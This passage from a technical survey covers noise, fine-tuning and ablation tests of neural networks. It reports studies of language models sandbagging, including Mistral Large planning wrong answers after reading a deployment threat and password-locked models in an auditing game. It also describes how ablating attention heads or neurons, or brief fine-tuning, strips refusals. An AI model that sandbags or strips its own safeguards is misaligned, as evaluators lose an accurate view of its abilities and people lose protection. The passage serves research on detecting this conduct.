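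When a run produces no failures, increasing σ until about 1% of copies fail and then applying the formula is usually more informative than running more trials at the same σ. A few thousand trials are enough at the larger σ. The estimate assumes that the boundary stays roughly flat out to the larger distance and that the noise has not made the image unrecognisable.

Developers can use noise to obtain a guarantee by replacing the model with a new classifier, a method called randomized smoothing. The new classifier returns the label that the original network gives most often to noisy copies of the image. If 99% of copies at σ = 0.1 get the same label, no change shorter than 0.23 can alter the new classifier's answer. This distance is the same as in the earlier example because both follow from the same theorem. Developers estimate the 99% by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence.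 It covers only the new classifier, and the original network may still fail on a much smaller change.

### When an adversarial failure predicts failures in noise

A tester may also want to use a successful attack to judge the risk from ordinary noise. Rossolini first compared the two on images that the network ResNet-50 had labelled correctly. He tried up to 700,000 random perturbations of a given size on each image and counted the image as a failure if any of them changed the label. Adversarial attacks of the same size still caused far more failures, except when the size was large.

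He then defined a measure that uses noise biased toward an attack. Let v be the direction of the attack. The tester draws Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 for each pixel value, adds κ times v, and rescales the result to the size of the attack. The measure is the share of draws that change the label. The noise is isotropic at κ = 0 and becomes more like the attack as κ grows. The average cosine between a draw and v is about κ/√(d + κ²).

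Rossolini used κ = d^(1/4) as the main reference point. For ImageNet this is about 20, which gives an average cosine of 0.05. The table shows results for ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet images, with 256 noise draws per image. The first two columns of figures give results with a limit on the change to each pixel value, and the last two give results with a limit on the length of the whole change.

| Attack | Attack succeeds (8/255 per pixel value) | Biased noise succeeds | Attack succeeds (length 2) | Biased noise succeeds |
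|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 100% | 6.9% |
| FGSM, one step | 90.9% | 14.4% | 88.3% | 20.0% |
| Rossolini's noisy attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 97.3% | 26.6% |

PGD almost always succeeded, but noise biased towards the direction it had found rarely caused a failure. The one-step attack succeeded less often, but noise biased towards its directions caused failures more often than with PGD. Biased noise caused the most failures when it used directions from Rossolini's own attack, because that attack averages gradients over noisy points around its current direction, which favours failures that survive some noise.

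Part of the gap between the first two columns may come from how the noise was rescaled. When the largest change to any pixel value is 8/255, Gaussian noise changes most other values much less, while PGD changes many of them by the full 8/255. The biased noise is therefore smaller overall than the PGD perturbation. The last two columns don't have this problem, and the gap between them is nearly as large.

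Rossolini concludes that PGD mostly exploits very narrow failure regions, but the figures are also compatible with wide ones. Biased noise of length 2 with a cosine of 0.05 moves the image only about 0.1 along the attack's direction, v. If the boundary is flat and lies 0.5 away along v, the attack succeeds easily and the biased noise almost never does, even though half of the space counts as a failure. The measure therefore depends on how far away the failure region is along v, as well as on how wide it is.

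The reference point also favors the attacks. Rossolini calls it statistically plausible because the added push is small compared with the total length of the noise. But the push is about 20 standard deviations along v, and isotropic noise would reach that distance in fewer than one in 10⁸⁰ draws. At κ = 20, the ranking of images by risk still resembled their ranking under isotropic noise, so the measure can help identify the more vulnerable images, but it greatly overestimates how often ordinary noise will cause a failure.

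These results do not contradict those of Ford and colleagues, because Rossolini compared changes of equal size, while Ford and colleagues compared a short adversarial change with much longer noise. An adversarial failure predicts failures in noise only if it is close enough for the noise to reach. Under the half-space model, the earlier check for random noise applies, which multiplies the distance to the nearest failure by √d and divides by the length of the noise. For an ImageNet image and noise of length 2, a failure at a distance of 0.01 gives 1.9 standard deviations, or about one failure in 40 draws. At a distance of 0.05 the result is 9.7, and noise will practically never cause the failure. Recording the shortest attack that works is therefore more useful than recording only whether an attack succeeds at a fixed size.

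At κ = 5, the images that failed under most noise draws were mainly ones the model had labelled with low confidence. Images labelled with high confidence rarely failed under noise, although many were vulnerable to a full attack.

### Whether adversarial inputs resemble ordinary mistakes

An adversarial failure that random noise never produces could still reveal something about the mistakes a model makes on ordinary inputs. This is hard to test with photographs, because nobody can say exactly which altered photographs could occur naturally. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) instead generated images of curves and trained a network to tell whether each curve crosses itself. They could calculate the correct answer for every curve, and changing a curve's parameters always produced another image of the same kind.

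After training on 66 million images, the network classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. Its mistakes were mostly on hard images. About 53% of them were so close to the true dividing line that a tiny change to the curve would have changed the correct answer, compared with 6% of all images. But changing pixel values directly, with a perturbation that was hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. These failures occurred on both easy and hard images.

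The most effective attack that changed only the parameters of the curve left accuracy at 94.8%, and the images it succeeded on tended to be harder than average. Its failures were thus somewhat better examples of the network's ordinary mistakes than those found by the pixel attack, which were poor examples. A tester who cares about ordinary use should restrict a guided search to inputs that could really occur. This restriction would be wrong for testing against attackers, who can submit any image.

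### Measuring and improving robustness to noise

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a model's answer stays correct under random perturbations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents it as a compromise between average accuracy, which allows brittle models, and worst-case robustness, which can be too conservative. Zhang and colleagues compared probabilistic and worst-case robustness on 229 trained models. The table gives some of their results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The noise figures count only images that the network labelled correctly without noise, while the AutoAttack figures count all images.

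| Training | Accuracy without noise | Correct under noise up to 0.03 | Correct under noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| With uniform random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
| With PGD perturbations | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

Under weak noise, the three networks look almost equally robust, although one withstands nearly half of the attacks and the others withstand none. Stronger noise separates them better, as the half-space formula suggests. Training on noise raised the score under strong noise from 47% to 70%, but the network still withstood none of the AutoAttack attacks. A good score is therefore weaker evidence about the worst case if the developer trained the model on the same kind of noise the tester uses.

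Training on PGD perturbations gave the best results under both noise and attack, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 percentage points. Developers who mainly need robustness to noise may be able to use milder training. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) train on adversarial examples but give less weight to the most extreme ones, and report consistent improvements in probabilistic robustness.

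All such scores depend on the noise distribution. Pixel noise may be a reasonable model of a poor camera sensor, but not of fog. Ford and colleagues found that training on noise or on adversarial perturbations made classifiers less accurate on images with severe fog or low contrast. For testers who do not know the real distribution, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes learning a deliberately pessimistic one and measuring the failure rate under it. If the tester knows which disturbances the model will encounter, sampling those directly gives a failure rate that is easier to interpret.

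## Adding noise to a model's weights

A tester can also change the model itself instead of its inputs. The tester usually adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight, runs the noisy model on a fixed set of questions, and repeats this with larger values of σ until the answers turn into nonsense. Most models score lower as σ grows. If a model scores much higher with noise, something was probably holding its score down, because random damage is very unlikely to create an ability that the model lacked.

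### Detecting deliberate underperformance

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) used this effect to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, which could hide a dangerous ability from evaluators. They prompted some models to answer wrongly. They also used password-locked models, which developers fine-tune to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Both are planted failures, which researchers build in to measure whether a test finds them.

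The test has four steps:

1. Measure the model's score without noise, b.
2. For each of 100 values of σ, from 0.0001 to 0.01, add fresh noise to the original weights and measure the score again.
3. Take the highest score from this sweep, m, and calculate the improvement ratio, m/b.
4. Run the sweep five times and keep the highest ratio.

The table shows some of the results. The figures for Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large come from one test each, and the others are averages.

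| Model | Cause of underperformance | Questions | Ratio without underperformance | Ratio with underperformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium | Prompt | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral 7B | Prompt | Hazardous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | Prompt | Hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Prompt | General knowledge | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | Password lock | School maths | 1.00 | 5.00 |
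| Mistral Large | Warning in a file | School maths | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Models that were not underperforming often have ratios slightly above 1, because m is the best of hundreds of scores and some scores rise by chance. So a ratio of 1.18 is much weaker evidence of sandbagging than one of 2.48.

A high ratio can also arise without any hidden knowledge. Phi-3 Medium was prompted to get the vast majority of questions wrong. Its ratio of 10.29 means its score without noise was below 10%, since no score can exceed 100%. Guessing on questions with four options gives 25%, so noise that merely turned its answers into guesses would have produced a ratio of at least 2.5. Testers should therefore check that the noisy score is above chance, although a score far below chance is also a sign that the model can identify the correct answers.

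The most realistic case was Mistral Large, because its prompt asked it to do its best on school maths problems and nobody told it to underperform. Before each problem, the model's context included a file with a warning that if it scored above 5% on arithmetic, the developers would not deploy it and would remove its knowledge of arithmetic. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems, and two noisy copies solved all 30. A tester might not have needed noise here, because the model's written reasoning sometimes included a plan to answer wrongly. Deleting one remark about monitoring from the prompt also restored full performance.

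To judge from the ratio whether a model was sandbagging, Tice and colleagues trained a small decision-tree classifier on the results from all models but one and tested it on the remaining model. They repeated this for every model, and the average accuracy was 96.2%, compared with 86.7% for a simpler linear classifier. Most of the examples came from models following a prompt, so accuracy may be lower for models that learn to sandbag during training.

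Testers don't need to know where in the weights the sandbagging originates, because many different random changes disrupt it. In 82% of cases, a single sweep on an underperforming model gave a higher ratio than any sweep on the same model when it was not underperforming. The figure was 58% on maths problems, but at that rate at least one of five independent sweeps would succeed about 99% of the time.

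Adding noise with σ = 0.001 to a model with 7 billion weights moves the weights a total distance of about 84, but typically only 0.001 along any one direction. If sandbagging depended on a single direction, the noise would probably leave it intact. The results probably occur because sandbagging requires several steps, such as detecting the instruction and producing a plausible wrong answer, and damage to any of them can restore the correct answer.

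The noise must also disrupt the sandbagging before it damages the ability the tester wants to measure. Tice and colleagues warn that the effect may be weaker on harder tasks, such as software engineering, if those tasks depend on more fragile abilities.

### Noise and training in an auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried noise on models designed to be hard to catch. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a game in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which ones sandbagged. The two that did were called Cedar and Oak. Cedar, which has 70 billion weights, imitated a much weaker model on many tasks unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking puzzles that required software tools. The blue team classified one of the five models correctly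 before it was allowed to train them, and two afterwards.

The researchers tried noise only after the game, when they knew the answers. On tasks where Cedar and Oak sandbagged, the improvement ratio averaged 1.094 ± 0.116. On tasks where they performed well, it averaged 1.038 ± 0.076. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the two sets of ratios overlapped so much that a single ratio was weak evidence of whether a model had sandbagged.

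The same method typically gave ratios of about 2 for models prompted to sandbag. Part of this difference arises because a higher starting score leaves less room for the ratio to grow. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, Cedar scored 75% without the password and 90% with it, so a full recovery would give a ratio of only 1.2, while a model that starts at 25% can triple its score. The share of lost performance that noise recovers would be a fairer measure, but in a real audit the auditor does not know how much performance is missing.

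Adding noise also failed to distinguish sandbagging from ordinary underperformance. Fine-tuning had accidentally lowered some of Cedar's and Oak's scores, even with the password. Whether or not the password was present, the improvement ratio tended to be higher the further a score had fallen below the original model's (a correlation of 0.74).

The blue team's most effective method was fine-tuning, a form of gradient-guided search in weight space. For each task, they chose a question that the model under test usually got wrong and a transcript in which a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, solved it. They fine-tuned the model on this single transcript for up to 64 passes, tested it at several points during training and kept the best score. The table combines results from the game with later results from Taylor and colleagues.

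| Model | Task | Score before training | Score after training | Score with password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar (sandbagging) | BIG-Bench Hard | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| Cedar (sandbagging) | Hacking puzzles | 31% | 59% | 58% |
| Oak (sandbagging) | Hacking puzzles | 28% | 64% | 41% |
| Maple (benign) | BIG-Bench Hard | 91% | 91% | – |
| Baobab (benign) | Hard science questions | 55% | 65% | – |
| Baobab (benign) | Tic-tac-toe | 28% | 98% | – |

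Training restored full performance wherever a model sandbagged, but it also improved some benign models. The tic-tac-toe gain is easy to explain because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the transcript. The gain of ten percentage points on science questions was harder to explain without sandbagging, and the blue team continued to believe, wrongly, that Baobab was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the tasks being tested to remove any sandbagging, even if they cannot tell whether the models were sandbagging.

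Training also had to be on the right task. Fine-tuning Oak on a reasoning question raised its reasoning score by seven percentage points but did not improve its score on the hacking puzzles. Training Cedar and Oak to comply with harmful requests recovered no performance, although this method had exposed sandbagging in earlier studies.

The comparison somewhat favors training, because training used a correct solution and noise did not. On BIG-Bench Hard, noise raised Cedar's score by up to 25%, about as much as training did. Taylor and colleagues think that with great effort, noise might have approached the results of training, though with false positives. Noise could be useful on tasks where testers can score answers but cannot supply a good demonstration. Training may also work less well outside this game, since password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag in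 pursuit of a goal.

### Why refusals survive noise but not fine-tuning

Random noise often leaves refusals intact. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, researchers at Georgia Tech and IBM applied their random-direction test to four open chat models. They scaled each direction to the layer's weights, so a distance of 0.5 meant adding a vector half as long as the layer's weight vector. The models refused harmful requests as reliably as before near the original weights, but refusals collapsed abruptly further out. The researchers called the region around the original weights where refusals stayed reliable a safety basin.

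Fine-tuning one of these models, Llama 2 7B Chat, on ten harmful examples raised the share of 520 harmful requests that it answered from 0.2% to 85.2%. With 100 harmful examples, the share rose to 95.4%, but mixing in 100 safe examples almost entirely prevented the increase.

These results also show that a model with a good score on the random test can still easily become unsafe through fine-tuning. The score is the average safety margin at distances of up to 0.5 along three random directions. Llama 2 scored 85 and another model, Vicuna, scored 73. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 answered 85% of harmful requests and Vicuna answered 89%.

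Researchers still use the test to compare training methods. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a score of 56.1 for its method and 21.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. *HarmRLVR* (2025) describes a model whose basin almost disappeared after reinforcement learning on harmful tasks. That model often failed even without noise, so an ordinary set of harmful prompts would have exposed the problem.

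Chen and colleagues also measured safety along the directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, rescaling these changes to the same length as the random noise. Refusals held up about as well as under random noise in the direction of further training on data similar to the original. They failed sooner in the direction of training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. They collapsed quickly in the direction of ten training steps on harmful examples, although the model's scores in maths, coding and general knowledge held up. Random noise therefore predicted the effect on refusals well for only the first of these three kinds of training.

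Much of this gap comes from the number of weights. In a model with 7 billion weights, random noise typically has to be about 84,000 times as long as a given fine-tuning update to move the weights equally far in that update's direction.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes the problem in terms of curvature, which measures how quickly refusal behaviour changes as the weights move away from their original values. For a small change Δ, the effect on refusals is roughly ½ Σ λᵢ(vᵢ·Δ)², where the vᵢ are perpendicular directions and λᵢ is the curvature along vᵢ. Isotropic noise of length L has an average squared movement of L²/d along each of the d directions, so its expected effect is ½L² times the average curvature. The worst change of the same length lies entirely along the most sharply curved direction, so its effect is ½L² times the largest curvature. If 1,000 of 7 billion directions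 have a curvature of 1 and the rest have none, the worst change has 7 million times the expected effect of the noise. The damage from fine-tuning depends on how much of the update lies along those 1,000 directions.

Fine-tuning can reach the sensitive directions even when it starts out at right angles to them. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), this can happen on a harmless task because the curvature of the training objective gradually bends the path towards them. A tester who examined only the first gradient would miss this, so it is safer to fine-tune the model and test the result.

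Chen and colleagues proved that the size of a model's basin does limit how much any fine-tuning can harm a smoothed version of the model. As with randomized smoothing of image classifiers, the guarantee does not cover the original model.

### Estimating the volume of a region in weight space

Random directions can also mislead a tester about how large a region is, not just how close its nearest edge is. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied the region around a trained network's weights where its outputs stay nearly the same. A larger volume means more settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, which suggests the behaviour is simpler. Scherlis and Belrose hope volume estimates will eventually help detect backdoors and other hidden behaviour.

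Let r(u) be the distance the weights can move in direction u before the outputs change by more than a chosen amount. In d dimensions, the volume of the region is a constant times the average of r(u)ᵈ over all directions. The simplest way to estimate this average is to draw directions at random, measure r(u) along each, and average the values of r(u)ᵈ.

A few rare directions can dominate the average because r(u) is raised to the power of the number of weights, which was 4,810 in the smallest network that Scherlis and Belrose tested. Suppose that r(u) is 1.01 for one direction in a million and 1 for all the others. Since 1.01⁴⁸¹⁰ is about 6 × 10²⁰, the rare directions contribute about 600 trillion times as much to the average as all the others combined. A tester who draws 3,000 directions has a 99.7% chance of drawing none of the rare ones.

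A region that is long in some directions and short in others causes the same problem. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that extends 1 unit from its centre along half of its 4,810 axes and 10 units along the other half. Its volume equals that of a sphere with a radius of 3.16, the geometric mean of 1 and 10. But a line from the centre in a random direction typically leaves the region after about 1.41 units, mostly because it runs partly along the short axes. Volume scales with the radius to the power of 4,810, so the typical estimate is about 1,700 orders of magnitude too small.

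The estimate is still unbiased, because very rare draws give enormous values that offset the low values from all the others. In practice, almost nobody will see such a draw. Scherlis and Belrose report that the simple method is very likely to give a result millions of orders of magnitude too small.

The correction uses gradients to choose better directions. Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight. A weight with small gradients can usually move further before the outputs change, so the method stretches each random direction u towards such weights to get a vector v. The stretching leaves volumes unchanged. The method then measures r along v and divides r(v/|v|)ᵈ by |v|ᵈ to correct for the stretching. This is a form of importance sampling, and the estimate remains unbiased.

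Testers can compare versions of this method without knowing the true volume. Each estimate is unbiased and never negative, so the chance that it is more than ten times too large is at most 10%. If one version's estimate is many orders of magnitude larger than another's, the larger one is therefore almost certainly closer to the true volume.

Scherlis and Belrose applied the method to Pythia 31M, a small language model, and estimated a one in 10^360,000,000 chance that randomly initialised weights would fall within its region. The correction raised the estimate so far above most of the uncorrected samples that drawing more random directions could not feasibly have matched it. But the underlying problem remained. In the smallest network, the final estimate was still almost equal to the largest single sample, and the researchers do not know how close any of their estimates are to the true volumes.

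Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the individual volume estimates. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another to do well on its training images but badly on a separate set. The second classifier had a smaller estimated volume both with and without the correction. Without the correction, though, a single extreme sample accounted for almost all of the first classifier's estimated volume.

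## Removing parts of a model to find what safety depends on

Ablation removes a few parts of a model completely, while noise changes every weight a little. Researchers use the term "random ablation" for two practices. In random removal, the tester picks the components to remove at random. In resample ablation, the tester picks a particular component and replaces its output with the output it produced on another, randomly drawn input. Random removal tends to miss small groups of components that matter. Resample ablation can also miss an important component, or make a component look more important than it is.

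### How often random removal hits the components that matter

Llama 2 7B Chat has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 in total. Suppose it stops refusing harmful requests only if three particular heads are all missing. There are about 178 million possible sets of three heads. A tester who removes a random 5% of the heads (51 of them) on each try will remove all three about once in 8,600 tries, and needs about 26,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

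Removing more heads at once improves these odds. A random set of 200 includes the three about once in 136 tries. But Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* that chat models of this size gave very short or incoherent answers once about 200 heads were missing. A tester learns little about safety from a model that has stopped refusing because it produces gibberish.

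Removing random sets of 51 heads still takes far fewer tests than trying all 178 million triples, because each set contains 20,825 triples. After a failure, the tester can restore heads a few at a time to find the ones responsible. The method works only if the model usually keeps refusing, and keeps making sense, after losing 51 random heads. If removing one head is enough to cause the failure, removing each head in turn is simpler and takes 1,024 tests.

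### What targeted removal has found

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) ablated all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 2 7B Chat one at a time. Most had almost no effect on safety, but a few had a large effect. The researchers scored each head by how much ablating it changed the model's next-token probabilities on a harmful request. This took about 6 hours on one GPU, whereas generating full answers for every head would have taken an estimated 850 hours. Ablating the highest-scoring head for each request raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 4% to 64%.

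Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked instead for individual weights that refusals depend on. They scored each weight by multiplying it by the derivative of the loss with respect to it, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They computed these scores once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. They removed weights that scored high on refusals but not on ordinary instructions. Removing under 3% of the weights made the model stop refusing harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. When they removed the weights with the highest refusal scores regardless of their scores on ordinary instructions, accuracy fell to about 35%, because many of those weights also mattered for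 ordinary tasks.

Removing 10% of the weights at random reduced accuracy to below 50% and also noticeably weakened safety. A tester who tried only random removal might have concluded that refusals fail only when the model's general abilities fail too.

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied base models, which refuse some harmful requests even without safety training. They used gradients to find a small set of neurons that would be enough to produce refusals on its own, and without which the model would comply. Removing random sets of the same size increased compliance much less. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports results for eight chat models, three of which are in the table.

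| Source | Model | Part removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | One head per request | Harmful requests answered | 4% | 64% |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | Under 3% of weights | Harmful requests answered | 0% | Over 90% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B (base) | 0.8% of feedforward neurons | Harmful requests answered | 33% | 89% |
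| *Targeted Neuron Modulation* | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.1% of feedforward activations | Refusal rate | 87% | 2% |
| *Targeted Neuron Modulation* | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.1% of feedforward activations | Refusal rate | 86% | 18% |
| *Targeted Neuron Modulation* | Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 0.1% of feedforward activations | Refusal rate | 90% | 58% |

Some of these figures may overstate the loss of safety. Zhou and colleagues and Wei and colleagues counted a request as answered if the reply lacked stock refusal phrases, but ablation can remove the phrases without removing the refusal. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) describes a model that lost its formulaic refusals after 50 neurons were ablated but still warned that the request was harmful or illegal. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) compares keyword scoring with scoring by a judge model, using models that handle both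 images and text. In Qwen3-VL-32B, ablation reduced refusals by 28 percentage points under keyword scoring but by only 4.5 points under the judge model. In the much smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, the reductions were 22.5 and 21 points, so the ablation did change that model's decisions.

A model may have more than one critical set. When Yu and colleagues repeated their search on the same model, the sets they found overlapped by 26% on average, measured as the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. For sets of equal size, this means about 41% of each set's neurons also belong to the other, so removing one set also removes part of the other.

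Freezing a critical set of weights may not keep a model safe either. Wei and colleagues froze the 48% of weights that scored highest for safety and then fine-tuned the model on 100 ordinary instructions. It answered 94% of harmful requests, the same share as when no weights were frozen.

### Why removing one part can understate its importance

Removing one component at a time does not always reveal a critical one. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that zeroing any one of a model's 336 attention heads had no effect on its refusals, while removing much more made the model produce the same garbage on harmful and harmless prompts. The paper takes this as evidence against a small refusal circuit made of heads or layers, though its experiments did not cover neurons. Another possible explanation is self-repair, in which other components compensate for the missing one.

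In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed self-repair in a language model with 7 billion weights. When they ablated an attention layer that helped the model recall a fact, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. The model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads do much of the copying of the right name. The model's score for "Mary" is normally 2.57 higher than its score for "John", and removing the three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

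If either of two attention heads is enough to produce a refusal, removing them one at a time will make both look irrelevant. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a backup head above a head of another kind 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single removals. It needs only two extra runs per head, but the tester must already know which heads are the main ones.

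*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures how much of a head's contribution other components replace when the head is ablated. It compares the head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token with the drop in that score after the ablation. If a head contributes 0.5 but the score drops by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score improved after the ablation.

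Possibly 30% of this self-repair came from normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so normalisation scales up what remains, including other contributions to the correct answer. Self-repair can therefore occur without any other component taking over the removed head's function.

Some later components also counteract earlier ones all the time. For example, if a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this explains much of what looks like self-repair. In four chat models that judged statements true or false, they gradually reduced, then reversed, the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most for the verdict.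 Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of these had been opposing the signal. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in this experiment.

Self-repair is usually incomplete, so ablation is still useful. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components matter far more than the rest, so they often stay at the top of the ranking even when ablation greatly underestimates their importance. Components of moderate importance are easier to misclassify.

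### What to put in place of the missing output

A component's output goes into later calculations, so a tester who removes the component has to put something in place of its output. An ablation can therefore do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call deletion (the model loses information it needed) and spoofing (the replacement gives it misleading information). In the example about Mary and John, a replacement taken from a sentence about Tom and Anna might push the model towards "Anna", so that it does worse than if it had only lost the information from the head.

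To minimise spoofing, Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation, which replaces the output with the constant a* that least disturbs the model's predictions:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the task's inputs x.

Here M(x) is the normal prediction, M(x, a) is the prediction when the component always outputs the value a, and L measures the difference between them. Gradient descent finds a*, usually starting from the component's average output. The table shows results for the heads and feedforward layers of GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name.

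| Method | Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | 11.1% |
| Mean ablation | The component's average output on the task | 33.0% |
| Resample ablation | Its output on another random input | 17.7% |

All four methods remove all the information the component carried about the current input, so any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing. For the median component, this extra damage was 82% of the damage measured by resample ablation. Resample ablation averages the damage over many replacement values, so on average it can never do less damage than optimal ablation, which uses the least damaging value. The 82% figure comes from one task on a small model, and the share may be different for refusals in large chat models.

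Resample ablation can also miss an important component. Suppose one head detects that a request is harmful, and the tester uses only harmful prompts. The replacement output comes from another harmful request and still signals harm, so the model still refuses and the head looks irrelevant. Optimal ablation has the same problem, since a constant that always signals harm would preserve every refusal. The tester can avoid this by including harmless prompts both when choosing the replacement and when measuring the effect.

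The result also depends on which input supplies the replacement. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts and found that the effects varied substantially between them, so a single random replacement is not enough.

The ablation method can change the conclusion about safety. Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of ablating one to five attention heads in Llama 2 7B Chat, chosen for a whole set of harmful requests. Making the heads attend equally to all the tokens so far raised the share of harmful requests the model answered by an average of 63 to 68 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Reducing the heads' outputs to almost zero raised it by at most 2 points. The two methods also identified mostly different heads as important.

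Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads extract information about harm, and that zeroing can make an important head look unimportant because other parts of the model do the same thing. Spoofing could also explain the difference. A head that attends equally to everything still sends a blurred summary to later layers, which might then process the request as harmless. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) similarly reports that zeroing up to 20 supposed safety heads changed at most one refusal in each of three models, although prompts that diverted attention in the layers containing those heads often stopped the models from refusing.

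Damage from spoofing misleads a tester who wants to know whether the model needs a component. It still matters for security, because an attacker may be able to make the component produce a misleading output.

### Scoring every component at once with attribution patching

Llama 2 7B has about 352,000 feedforward neurons, so ablating each one separately takes about 352,000 runs per prompt. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate all of these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces the derivatives. Let M be the score that the tester cares about, a the component's normal output and a′ its replacement. The two methods then calculate:

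- Activation patching: M(a′) − M(a)
- Attribution patching: (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

Attribution patching assumes that the gradient ∇M(a) stays constant from a to a′. Wei and colleagues used the same approximation to estimate the effect of setting weights to zero.

The gradient approximation can fail badly when attention is saturated, meaning that a head gives almost all of its attention to some tokens and almost none to others. Suppose a head gives a token 0.1% of its attention, and the replacement raises that token's attention score by 10. The token's estimated new share is about 1.1%, but its true share is about 96%, because attention weights depend exponentially on the scores. *AtP\** (2024) reduces this error by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

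Effects that cancel cause another kind of error. Suppose replacing a head's output lowers the refusal score by 1.0 through one path and raises it by 0.9 through another. The true effect is −0.1, but if the method underestimates the first path by 10%, its estimate is zero. Effects can also cancel across prompts, which is why Wei and colleagues took absolute values before averaging.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared attribution patching's estimates with the true patching effects for connections between components. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice as large as the true effects. The method still found known circuits better than an automated search that used real ablations, so inaccurate scores can produce a useful ranking. The scores are less useful for finding backups, because a dormant backup has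 little effect on the intact model. In the test by Gong and colleagues, attribution patching ranked a backup head above another head only 65% of the time.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change. They estimate this error with the second-order term ½δᵀHδ, where δ is a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. Dividing the size of this term by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score. A score well below 1 suggests the estimate is accurate, while a score near 1 means the error could be as large as the estimate.

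Adding the second-order term to the estimate takes about three times as much computation as a single backward pass for each component, so Zhang and Wang add it only for components with unreliable estimates. For large changes, they split the path from a to a′ into several steps and correct each one. Using five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

In the attention example, the first-order estimate is a rise of 1 percentage point and the second-order term is about 5 points. The reliability score is therefore 5, which correctly marks the estimate as unreliable. But adding the two terms gives a corrected estimate of only about 6 points, and the true rise is about 96. A tester who needs to know the effect of a flagged component should ablate it.

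### How to confirm a candidate, and what random removal is for

Attribution patching is best used to produce a list of candidates, which the tester can check as follows:

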